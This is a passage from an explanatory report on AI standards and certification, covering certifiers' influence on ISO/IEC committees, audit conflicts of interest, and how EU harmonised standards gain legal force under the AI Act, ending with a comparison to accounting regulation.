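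Certifiers also take part through associations that ISO lists as SC 42 liaisons. The TIC Council's liaison is limited to a working group, but two others have category A liaisons: the Independent International Organisation for Assurance, which represents large certifiers, and the Cloud Security Alliance, which runs its own assurance registry. A large certifier can make the same argument through its association and through several national committees.

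### CASCO and the joint group on AI schemes

ISO's Committee on Conformity Assessment (CASCO) writes the rules for assessors, including ISO/IEC 17021-1 and the standard for accreditation bodies. Countries vote on these documents, but many of the experts who draft them work for certifiers and accreditors. Certifiers therefore help write their own impartiality rules. They know especially well how an audit can go wrong, but they also have to follow any remedy they propose.

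ISO and IEC's drafting rules limit what certifiers can gain from helping to write standards. A committee must write requirements so that a supplier, a buyer or an independent body could each assess whether a product meets them. A certifier on SC 42 therefore can't make third-party certification a requirement of an AI standard, so the demand for certificates has to come from buyers, insurers or the law.

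A joint working group of CASCO and SC 42, JWG 6, is writing ISO/IEC 42007. The document will guide people who design schemes for certifying AI systems, rather than the organisations that build them. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *New Work Item Proposal (NP)* (2024) argues that certification to ISO/IEC 42001 was "now well underway" and that this cleared the way for product certification. The proposal lists certifiers, accreditors and scheme owners among the beneficiaries.

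The proposal came from ANSI, however, not from a certifier, and the named proposer had a Microsoft email address. A large developer may well prefer one certificate that many countries accept to a separate assessment in each.

The proposed project leader was Susanne Kuch of DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body. She was also the editor of ISO/IEC 42006, the rules for certifiers, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). At that meeting SC 42 approved the joint group without a recorded objection. An accreditation body has less reason than a certifier to want lenient rules, because it does not sell certificates. But certifiers pay for accreditation, and a new kind of certificate usually means more work for the accreditor too.

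ISO lists ISO/IEC 42007 as a draft in the enquiry phase, and DAkkS expects publication in late 2027. The document will be guidance, and each scheme's owner will still choose what to test. Japan's AI safety institute (AISI Japan, 2026) asks whether a traditional, static assessment can adequately evaluate something that keeps changing. It also notes that CASCO is revising ISO/IEC 17067, the general guide to certification schemes that ISO/IEC 42007 builds on.

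### From private scheme to international standard

Certifiers can develop their own audit criteria without waiting for a standards committee. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) presents an audit catalogue that the certifier TÜV AUSTRIA developed with a university in Linz. The catalogue covers software security, functional requirements, data quality, data protection and ethics, but only for low-risk systems that learn from labelled examples. TÜV AUSTRIA planned to extend it in response to field experience, research and "market demands".

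A national body could propose a catalogue like this for adoption by ISO and IEC. A private scheme can also succeed more slowly, by creating a market that ISO later decides to serve. In 1999 a group of national standards bodies and certifiers, including BSI, Det Norske Veritas and SGS, published OHSAS 18001, a specification for managing health and safety at work. ISO had declined to write one, but the certifiers' customers wanted a specification to be certified against, and many companies bought certificates. ISO eventually started its own project, with BSI running the secretariat, and in 2018 published ISO 45001, which replaced OHSAS 18001.

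Countries voted on ISO 45001 in the normal way, and it was not a copy of an earlier standard. But by then, auditing health and safety as a management system was an established business, and a very different kind of standard would have disrupted it.

### The December 2022 exercise

The best-documented attempt to involve certifiers in an AI standard is the workshop that BSI and the accreditation body UKAS held on the draft of ISO/IEC 42001. Certifiers usually build a scheme only after a standard is widely used, but McGarr explains that BSI wanted to know, while the draft could still be changed, whether it met the practical needs of certifiers and their customers. The organisers also wanted certifiers to understand how important the standard was.

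The AI Standards Hub gives 10 January 2023 as the closing date for comments, which left little time. Many of the certifiers asked what particular terms meant. The workshop also covered the difference between the controls in Annex A, which use "shall", and the guidance in Annex B, which uses "should". Participants discussed how the standard would fit with ISO/IEC 42006, which was then at an early stage. McGarr reports that participants agreed on many comments and found it useful to be involved so early.

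McGarr does not list the comments or say which of them the UK committee accepted. The UK's comments then joined those of other countries in a process whose working papers are not public, so it does not seem possible to trace any clause of the published standard to the workshop. Most of the requests to clarify a term were probably minor, but a definition can determine whether a company has to include a system in its audit.

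The certifiers' involvement continued after publication. UKAS asked them to say by 31 March 2024 whether they wanted to offer ISO/IEC 42001 certification, and used the answers to gauge demand for accreditation. It then ran a pilot with selected certifiers. One of them, ISOQAR, contributed to its "early refinement", according to EW News. Some certifiers helped UKAS develop the process by which it would assess them. Consulting certifiers is a sensible way to find practical problems, but UKAS also needs advice from people who rely on certificates and don't sell them.

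### What certifiers add, and what they gain

Certifiers help most by judging whether a clause can be audited. Suppose a draft requires a developer to make its models "acceptably safe". Two auditors could examine the same developer and reach opposite conclusions. A certifier might propose that the developer instead set written safety criteria, test each model against them and keep the results. Auditors could then check the records and would mostly agree.

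The new clause is easier to audit, but it is a different requirement, and a developer with weak criteria would pass. To prevent this, the committee would have to write the criteria itself, which requires evidence about the models. Certifiers mostly lack that evidence, so if the committee takes only their advice, the standard will tend to describe procedures and leave the level of safety to the developer.

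Consistency between auditors is the main argument for ISO/IEC 42006. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 42006*, the proposal for the standard, says that common rules on auditor experience and audit time would make certificates comparable. It adds that comparable certificates would help countries recognise each other's certificates and simplify market access for the companies that buy them.

The audit-time table shows how public and commercial interests can coincide. A minimum number of days stops a cheap certifier from selling a two-day audit of a large company, but each extra day also earns certifiers more fees. Judging whether the minimum is too high or too low would require independent evidence about how long a thorough audit takes.

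Certifiers also gain from committees' choice of management-system standards. Many already audit information security, so they can adapt their existing staff and methods to another standard of this type. But few have the skills to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

Market size also affects certifiers' incentives. In BSI research published in October 2025, 26% of business leaders said their organisation was taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. A certifier that wants to sell many certificates has little reason to spend its experts' time on requirements specific to frontier developers, so neglect may be a likelier problem for frontier AI than capture. There is no direct evidence that certifiers have weakened an AI standard, and national bodies would have had to vote for any weakened version.

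### BSI as publisher and certifier

BSI is unusual because it both publishes standards and certifies companies against them. *Shaping trust in AI* (BSI, 2024) states that BSI's Royal Charter covers its role as national standards body as well as its training, testing and certification business. BSI published the British edition of ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 and sells training courses and accredited certification for it, so it can charge the same company for the text, the course and the audit.

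BSI is also seeking to become a notified body under the EU's AI Act, while it votes on European AI standards as a member of CEN and CENELEC. BSI and UKAS helped found a British consortium on the future of the AI assurance profession. BCS, the professional body that chairs the consortium, lists recommendations on the industry's growth among its first-year aims.

Other national bodies both set standards and certify companies. One is NSAI, Ireland's national standards body. Two of the five people who lead SC 42's own working groups represent NSAI, and one of those groups is responsible for ISO/IEC 42001.

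The impartiality rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1, as NABCB reproduces them, mainly address a different conflict, between auditing a company and advising it:

- The ban on consultancy extends to every other part of the same legal entity and to any organisation the certifier controls.
- A certifier that has done a company's internal audits should wait two years before certifying that management system. The same gap applies after consultancy by a body related to the certifier.
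- It may not suggest that certification would be easier or cheaper with a particular consultant.
- It must identify threats to its impartiality, including those from ownership, shared resources, finances, training and marketing, and consult a balanced group of interested parties about them.

ISO/IEC 42006 allows a certifier's staff to teach public courses on AI management systems if the staff give only generic information. This permission doesn't cover training at a single client's offices. So BSI can sell a course to the public and then certify companies whose employees attended it.

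None of these rules prevents a certifier from belonging to an organisation that publishes standards. Publishing a standard is not consultancy, because every buyer gets the same text. Under the rules, the certifier decides whether shared ownership threatens its impartiality, and the accreditation body checks that judgement.

How much harm this does is unclear. The committee decides the content of a standard, not BSI's staff. The December 2022 workshop also gave BSI's competitors access to the draft and to committee members. BSI did not obviously get a head start either. UKAS gave BSI its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in November 2025, ten months after Anthropic announced its certificate from Schellman.

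The more plausible risk is that BSI will gradually come to promote standards that lead to certificates, because they earn the group more than those that don't. Its staff decide which proposals to publicise and whom to invite to workshops. Spain's national body moved its certification business into a separate company in 2017, and UL, the American product-safety organisation, has also separated certification from standard-setting. Separation could make it harder for BSI to offer free committee seats, which certification income may help to fund. A smaller first step would be to publish how much BSI earns from certification against each standard it helped to write.

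### Auditors in Gujarat

Every certifier has a conflict of interest because its client chooses and pays it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certifier to evaluate its sources of income and demonstrate that commercial pressure does not compromise its impartiality, but it does not stop the client from paying. The best evidence on whether this conflict matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

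Gujarat requires its more polluting industrial plants to have a yearly audit by a private firm, which measures emissions and sends the results to the state regulator. Plants chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial with 473 plants. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the usual system. The others had a new one:

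1. The trial assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements soon afterwards. These were the back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particulates, but back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing convenient numbers and not merely measuring badly.

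Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. The difference remained when the researchers compared the same audit firm's work under both systems, so better firms alone did not explain it. The plants also reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

The trial tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The results cannot be attributed to central payment alone, because auditors also knew that someone might repeat their measurements.

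AI certifiers may behave better than Gujarat's auditors did, because many are international firms with a reputation to protect and an accreditation body watches some of their audits. But a lenient AI auditor would be harder to catch. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again the next day and compare the two numbers, while an AI management-system audit depends more on judgement. The Gujarat trial is strong evidence that the conflict of interest can corrupt audits and that better incentives can fix much of the problem, but it does not measure how common false reports are in AI certification.

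### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

Reputation and official designation did not prevent a serious failure in the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant manufacturer. Its notified body, the large German certifier TÜV Rheinland, assessed PIP's quality system and the implants' design documents, which allowed PIP to sell the implants throughout the EU. For years PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants.

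According to a 2017 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice on a German patient's claim, TÜV Rheinland visited the implant maker PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone before each visit. Purchase records might have exposed the fraud, because PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

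The court held that EU law at the time imposed no general duty on a notified body to make unannounced visits, test products or inspect business records. But a notified body that had evidence that a product might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court left liability to national law. French courts reached conflicting decisions, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

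PIP deceived its auditor, TÜV Rheinland, and the case does not show that TÜV Rheinland knowingly approved bad implants. Client payment may still have mattered, since a certifier that insists on surprise visits can lose customers to one that doesn't. The EU's later Medical Devices Regulation addressed this by requiring every notified body to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of its products.

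An AI developer could similarly mislead an auditor by showing records for a carefully tested version of a model while customers use another, or by omitting a model that only its own staff use. An audit of procedures would probably miss this if the paperwork were in order. The auditor would need to draw its own sample from the running systems and compare it with the records.

### Which safeguards need a regulator

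Accreditation bodies and scheme owners could introduce some of these safeguards themselves. Others require somebody who can compel the developer to take part.

| Safeguard | Possible without a regulator? | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on advising audit clients | Yes, already an accreditation rule | Does not affect who pays |
| Disclosure of certifiers' role in drafting | Yes, by standards bodies | Data protection and committee confidentiality |
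| Unannounced checks of models in use | Yes, by contract | Secure access at short notice |
| Back-checks of a random sample of audits | Partly, by accreditation bodies | Few experts, and results that depend on judgement |
| Random assignment and central payment | Only if developers agree | Developers can choose an easier scheme |
| Penalties after a bad audit | Only loss of the certificate | No power to stop a model's release |

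Back-checks seem the most promising place to start. Each year, an accreditation body could choose a few audits at random, without telling the certifier in advance which ones, and send a second team to examine the same records. For model tests, the developer would have to keep the exact version tested, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a different result came from a careless auditor or a changed model. The second team should not depend on the certifier for its pay. Accreditation bodies earn fees from certifiers, so they have a milder form of the same conflict of interest.

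Random assignment is harder because any developer unhappy with its auditor could leave a voluntary pool and buy a certificate elsewhere. Very large customers or insurers might prevent this by accepting only certificates from the pool. Otherwise a legislature would have to make participation compulsory. Random assignment also requires enough competent auditors. If only three firms can test a frontier model, each developer will meet the same firms repeatedly, and the auditors may hesitate to offend a company to which they also hope to sell other services.

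In Gujarat, honest audit reports went to a regulator that could close a plant, which helps explain why the worst polluters cut their pollution the most. When a certification body audits an AI developer, even an honest report goes to the developer, which may keep selling its models without a certificate unless a customer or a law requires one.

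## How European standards gain legal force under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the most important law of this kind for AI. Before selling a "high-risk" AI system in the EU, such as software that ranks job applicants, a company (the "provider") must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Many providers may do this check themselves, but some need a certificate from an outside body.

The AI Act's requirements are broad. Article 15, for example, calls for an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. The EU relies on harmonised standards to supply the detail and gives providers who follow them a legal advantage.

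### From request to citation

A European standard gains legal force in five steps:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards and specifies which legal requirements they should cover. Its AI request names ten areas, including risk management, datasets, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity.
2. JTC 21 writes the drafts, while Commission officials observe.
3. National standards bodies hold a public enquiry and vote. If the draft passes, CEN and CENELEC publish it.
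4. The Commission checks the published text against the Act.
5. If the text is good enough, the Commission adopts a decision that puts the standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The reference consists of the number and title, not the text.

The document is an ordinary voluntary standard until the fifth step, after which a provider that follows the standard gains the presumption of conformity. The European Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because public authorities then have to disprove conformity.

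If a regulator doubts whether a recruitment tool keeps adequate logs, a provider that devised its own logging method has to persuade the regulator that the method satisfies the Act. The regulator has to show that the tool falls short if the provider followed a cited logging standard. Following that standard doesn't help the provider show that the tool meets the Act's accuracy requirements, because the presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. Each cited AI standard will have an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements.

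In its reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission wrote that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". This is slightly overstated, since an authority with good evidence can still rebut the presumption of compliance.

If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" under Article 41. These are technical rules that the Commission issues itself, and they give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. According to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), the Commission should first consider whether a delay is due to the technical complexity of the standard. Providers are under more pressure to follow common specifications than standards, because a provider that doesn't follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

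### Two judgments on what a harmonised standard is

The EU's Court of Justice has twice considered how a document written by a private committee can have this effect.

The first case concerned a youth centre in Dublin that James Elliott Construction built using crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings later cracked because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The contract required the stone to meet an Irish standard, the national version of a harmonised European one. When the builder sued, the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it had the power to interpret the European standard.

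In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the EU Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because such a standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal has cited it. Private bodies write the text, but the Commission requests it, supervises the work and decides on citation. Products that meet a cited standard are presumed to comply with EU law, but the court held that this presumption does not settle a contract dispute between a buyer and a seller. An Irish court could therefore still find that the stone Irish Asphalt had supplied was unfit for its purpose. An AI provider that follows a cited standard could likewise lose a contract case against a customer.

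The second case followed from the first. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel. The Commission refused, because the standards bodies sell these texts and claim copyright in them. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), the court annulled the refusal. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. It did not decide whether a harmonised standard can have copyright protection.

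The judgment gives people the right to request a cited standard, which is less convenient than finding it online next to the Act. In October 2026 the Commission proposed to write the access rules into legislation and set up registers of these standards, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani* (2026). Free access would help small AI companies in particular, but would reduce the sales income that pays for some of the standards bodies' work.

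### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not qualify

Article 17 of the Act requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have a quality management system. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 would have saved a lot of time, but the European Commission rejected it because its goals and definitions are not aligned with the quality management system the Act requires.

The definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act differ mainly on risk. In the standard, risk is the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad, and the organisation judges it against its own objectives. In the Act, risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the relevant harm is to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

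If a recruitment tool wrongly rejects some qualified women, the company could list this as one risk among several, next to the risk of losing customers if the tool becomes slower or more expensive, and decide that the current version is acceptable on balance. ISO/IEC 42001 would require the company to assess the effect on applicants but would let it set the criteria for what is acceptable, whereas the Act does not let it weigh discrimination against lost sales.

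The two systems also have different purposes. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage its AI work as a whole, while Article 17 is meant to ensure that each high-risk system a provider sells complies with the Act. Article 17 lists 13 things the quality management system must include, such as a strategy for regulatory compliance, tests before, during and after development, monitoring of systems already on the market, and procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

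This seems a good reason to write a separate standard. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will still have done some of the work, since both systems need clear responsibilities, records and internal checks. But the certificate gives it no presumption of conformity.

### Missed deadlines

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which they missed. In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request and moved the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, so providers might have to comply without any standards to follow.

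In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to hand six late drafts to a small group of experts, as part of a package of measures they called exceptional. They wanted the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The working groups would receive the finished drafts only for information and final comments.

Under the package, a draft that passes the public enquiry vote also no longer goes to a second vote, known as the Formal Vote. CEN-CENELEC instead leave the enquiry comments for the next version of the standard, which JTC 21 is to start on immediately after the current one is published.

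Some project leaders wanted the normal consensus process back. CEN and CENELEC stressed, correctly, that every national body and stakeholder could still take part in the enquiry, and a draft still needs the usual majority. But the package makes errors harder to correct. Normally, a country can vote for a draft, attach comments and expect the committee to consider them before publication. Under the package, a country that finds a serious error can either vote against the whole draft or wait for the next version. Meanwhile, the Commission might cite the uncorrected first version.

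The Commission's own check provides some protection. The drafters finished the risk management draft, prEN 18228, in December 2025 (its scope had changed, according to ETUC's newsletter), and the Commission received it before the public enquiry. Early review can catch a conflict with the Act, but the Commission may be less likely to notice a requirement that is legally sound but impractical.

### New dates for high-risk systems

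The delay eventually led the European Union to change the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have started to apply. Its recitals cite the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the change.

The duties now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education, credit and policing. They apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months, for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

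According to a document from the Austrian Parliament, the original proposal would have linked the dates to the availability of standards or other support. The European Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) therefore advises companies not to count on another extension.

Fixed dates seem the better choice. If the legal duties had applied only once the standards were ready, companies on JTC 21 would have had an incentive to draft slowly to postpone their own duties, though there is no evidence that anyone delayed the work for this reason. With fixed dates, however, providers may have little time to adapt if the remaining standards are late again.

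Providers can also avoid the new duties for a while by selling early. If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This exemption suits products such as a lift controller that stays the same for ten years. Software providers will probably lose it sooner, though there may well be disputes over what counts as a significant change to an AI system.

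### EN 18286 and the drafts behind it

EN 18286:2026, on quality management, was the first standard to complete all five steps. Its public enquiry began on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. The Commission then cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect to 14 October.

EN 18286 sets requirements and gives guidance for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It applies to providers in any sector and covers governance, control over the AI system's life cycle, documentation, and consistency in how providers develop and maintain AI. It also addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).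 The consumer organisation ANEC, which helped to write the standard, expects stronger safeguards against unsafe or misleading AI.

EN 18286 concerns how the provider works, so a provider could follow it fully and still lack a standard for how accurate its system must be or how well it must resist attack. CEN-CENELEC therefore overstates the standard's effect when it says that EN 18286 "changes everything".

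It is not entirely clear whether the presumption of conformity extends to Article 17, which covers quality management. In its request of June 2025, the European Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which set the requirements for the AI system itself. The law firm Arthur Cox nevertheless states in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026) that providers who implement EN 18286 will benefit from a presumption for Article 17. The Omnibus supports this reading, because it refers to a presumption for the obligations in both parts of the Act. The Commission is unlikely to have cited the standard otherwise, but a provider in a dispute might need a court to confirm that the presumption applies.

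The other requested standards were still under development in October 2026. The main ones with published drafts include:

- prEN 18228 on risk management, which went to national bodies for enquiry in May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).
- prEN 18229-1 on logging. iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows a Slovenian edition of the draft dated 1 July 2026.
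- prEN 18282 on cybersecurity, with a Slovenian edition of the same month in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026).

Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. These figures overstate the committee's progress, because the published documents include technical reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists, which do not provide a presumption of conformity.

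EN 18286 took about eleven and a half months from the start of its enquiry to citation. If the risk management standard takes as long, it could be cited in the Official Journal in spring 2027, around seven months before the duties for recruitment tools and other Annex III uses begin. This estimate assumes the draft passes the enquiry and the Commission accepts the result. Some of the other standards will probably arrive later.

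### Who assesses a high-risk system

Despite the name, providers of most high-risk uses in Annex III never need an outside auditor. The rules in Article 43 depend on the type of system:

| Type of system | Who assesses it | Why standards matter |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, education, credit, critical infrastructure, policing, migration, courts | The provider | They give the presumption of conformity, but the provider may use other methods |
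| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied cited standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | They decide whether the provider can avoid an outside assessment |
| AI in medical devices, toys, lifts and similar products | Whoever the law for that product requires | If that law allows self-assessment based on standards, the manufacturer must also apply standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the AI system |
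| AI in machinery, cars and aircraft | Whoever the law for that product requires | The AI Act mostly does not apply directly |

A provider that assesses itself checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system. An authority may review the evidence later. Software that helps decide asylum applications can therefore go into use after a check by the company that sells it. A system can be "high-risk" even if no outside body assesses it, and Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines take the same position on products.

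If the standards are not ready in December 2027, every provider of a new biometric system will need a notified body. Once the Official Journal cites a full set, providers that follow them will no longer need one. Certifiers who help draft these standards are therefore helping to end a compulsory market for their own services. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public authority replaces the private notified body.

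A notified body has more power than the certifiers who audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It examines the AI system's technical documentation and the provider's quality management system. It can access the training and testing data, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it runs its own. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the model, including its parameters. It then audits the quality management system periodically. Its certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and five years for AI in products. The provider still chooses and pays the notified body, as PIP did with TÜV Rheinland.

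To become a notified body, a certifier applies to the notifying authority in its own country. The authority checks the certifier's competence and independence and informs the Commission and the other member states. The designation covers only particular kinds of AI, identified by codes that the European Union introduced in the Omnibus. Some codes are for the product or biometric use, and others are for the underlying technology. A certifier could therefore qualify to assess medical devices but not face recognition.

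The Omnibus also makes it easier for certifiers to start assessing AI. Those that are already notified bodies under certain product laws may assess the AI in those products for 18 months, if their earlier designation covered some of the same requirements. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. They can use a single application for both laws where the product law provides for it.

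The Commission lists designated bodies in a public database, NANDO, where providers can check a certifier's scope. The Omnibus attributes the heavier burden on companies partly to delays in creating national conformity assessment frameworks, so there were probably few designated bodies in mid-2026. A shortage would matter most for biometrics and medical devices.

### General-purpose models

As of October 2026, according to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose AI models, the category that includes frontier AI. Article 40 of the Act allows such standards, and a developer that followed them would gain the presumption of conformity.

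The Commission instead points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which it presents as a practical tool similar to a harmonised standard. If the Commission has assessed the Code as adequate, developers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. However, the Omnibus states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity.

The difference may be smaller in practice, because the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models and would find it awkward to fine a developer for following a Code it had judged adequate. But it could reasonably decide that a developer had misapplied the Code, and the developer would then have to defend its approach without a presumption of conformity.

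Developers of these models have had legal duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The EU has started enforcing its rules for frontier developers before requesting standards for them, while it postponed the rules for recruitment software because the standards were late. The Code made the earlier enforcement possible because its drafters did not need the agreement of national standards bodies.

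JTC 21's work will still affect frontier developers through their customers. A company that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and it can't document the tool properly without information about the model. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the model's developer will supply. If a customer turns an existing chatbot into a high-risk system, the chatbot's original provider must also cooperate, unless it has clearly prohibited this. Large developers may find it easier to include that prohibition in their terms of use than to support every customer's assessment.

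If a frontier developer builds a high-risk system on its own model, the Commission's AI Office will supervise the system in most cases. If the system needs a third-party assessment before sale, the Commission is also responsible for that, whereas providers usually pick a private assessor.

EN 18286 took about 41 months from the Commission's first request to citation. At that pace, if the Commission requested standards for frontier models in January 2027, the first would be cited in June 2030. A reform the Commission proposed in October 2026 could shorten the wait. Prompt Media reports that the reform would let companies use some interim results to demonstrate conformity before a standard is finished, and would make more use of technical specifications from outside the European standards bodies. That could help documents from industry groups or foreign standards organisations gain legal effect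 faster, with less involvement from the national bodies that vote on standards today.

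## What accounting offers as a model

Investors rely on what companies publish about their own finances, much as customers and governments rely on what AI developers publish about their models. Most countries require listed companies to follow accounting standards written by an expert board and to pay an independent firm to audit their accounts. These laws, like the EU's AI Act, give legal force to standards that no legislature drafted. But the drafters of accounting standards are chosen differently from those under the AI Act, and auditors are checked much more publicly.

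### Reporting rules, audit rules and inspection

Accounting involves three jobs that are easy to confuse:

| Job | Question it answers | International body | US body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting reporting rules | How must a company measure and present its revenue, debts and so on? | International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) | Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) |
| Setting audit rules | What evidence does an auditor need before signing? | International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) | Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) |
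| Inspecting auditors | Did the auditor actually get that evidence? | None | PCAOB |

Suppose a software company sells a three-year contract for $3 million. A reporting standard determines how much of that counts as revenue this year. An audit standard specifies what the auditor should check, such as the contract and the payments. An inspector may later review the auditor's file to see whether the auditor made those checks.

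Other countries have their own inspectors, such as the Financial Reporting Council in the UK. Greece's regulator carried out 59 inspections in two years, according to Dnews' *Big Six Audit Firms Control Nearly 75% of Greece’s Market, Regulator Finds*.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, has the legal authority to set accounting and auditing standards itself. Its chief accountant, Hohl (2025), explains in *Statement In Connection With The 2025 AICPA Conference* that his office oversees both the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

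AI has rough equivalents of all three in ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 42006 and the accreditation bodies. However, ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set a method of measurement, so it can't make two developers' test results comparable in the way that accounting standards make two companies' profits roughly comparable.

### How the IASB works

The IASB belongs to the IFRS Foundation, a private non-profit. The Foundation's trustees appoint about a dozen board members for their expertise, with seats spread across world regions. Most have been auditors, company accountants, regulators, investors or academics. Full-time members must cut their ties with former employers.

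Public authorities supervise the trustees, not the board's technical work. A Monitoring Board, whose members include the SEC, the European Commission and Japan's financial regulator, approves the appointment of trustees but has no vote on standards.

The IASB normally writes a standard as follows:

1. Staff research the problem, and the board may publish a discussion paper.
2. The board publishes a full draft, usually for at least 120 days of public comment.
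3. It debates the comments in meetings that anyone can watch online.
4. A supermajority of members must approve the final text. Members who vote against it publish their reasons.
5. The board explains its decisions and the standard's likely effects, and reviews major standards after companies have used them.

Each country then decides whether to make the standard compulsory. More than 140 require IASB standards for most listed companies. The EU examines each standard before endorsing it, and in 2004 it left out parts of a standard on financial instruments. The United States uses FASB's standards for its own companies but lets foreign companies submit accounts prepared under IASB standards.

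A full-time IASB member has no other employer to please and has to defend a position in public, unlike most of the experts on ISO's committees. Having members like this would solve several of the problems with AI committees, including consultants with undisclosed clients. The disadvantage is that a small country would lose the vote on the text that it has at ISO. It could only refuse to adopt the standard, which would make it harder for its companies to attract foreign investors.

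Appointed experts aren't necessarily faster than national committees. The IASB published its full standard on insurance contracts in 2017, about 20 years after its predecessor began the work.

Accounting standard-setters can give in to political pressure. In October 2008, European governments wanted their banks to have the same freedom as American ones to stop valuing some assets at collapsing market prices. The trustees who oversee the International Accounting Standards Board let it skip public consultation, and the board changed the rule within days.

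The IASB's funding is also a weakness. The board cannot tax anyone, so it depends on contributions from countries and companies, income from sales and licences, and money from the large audit firms, whose clients have to apply its standards.

### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

American accounting had a weaker system until Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. A University of Wisconsin–Madison account describes how Enron's managers had recorded possible future profits as already earned. They had also hidden debts in separate partnerships.

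Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. An auditor who challenged Enron's managers therefore risked losing that work as well as the audit.

Andersen's staff also destroyed Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. It stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm was left.

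Large audit firms at the time reviewed each other's work. Deloitte's review of Andersen, published a few weeks after Enron's bankruptcy, was favourable. This should worry anyone who relies on peer evaluation, as accreditation bodies do to check each other.

Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made several changes:

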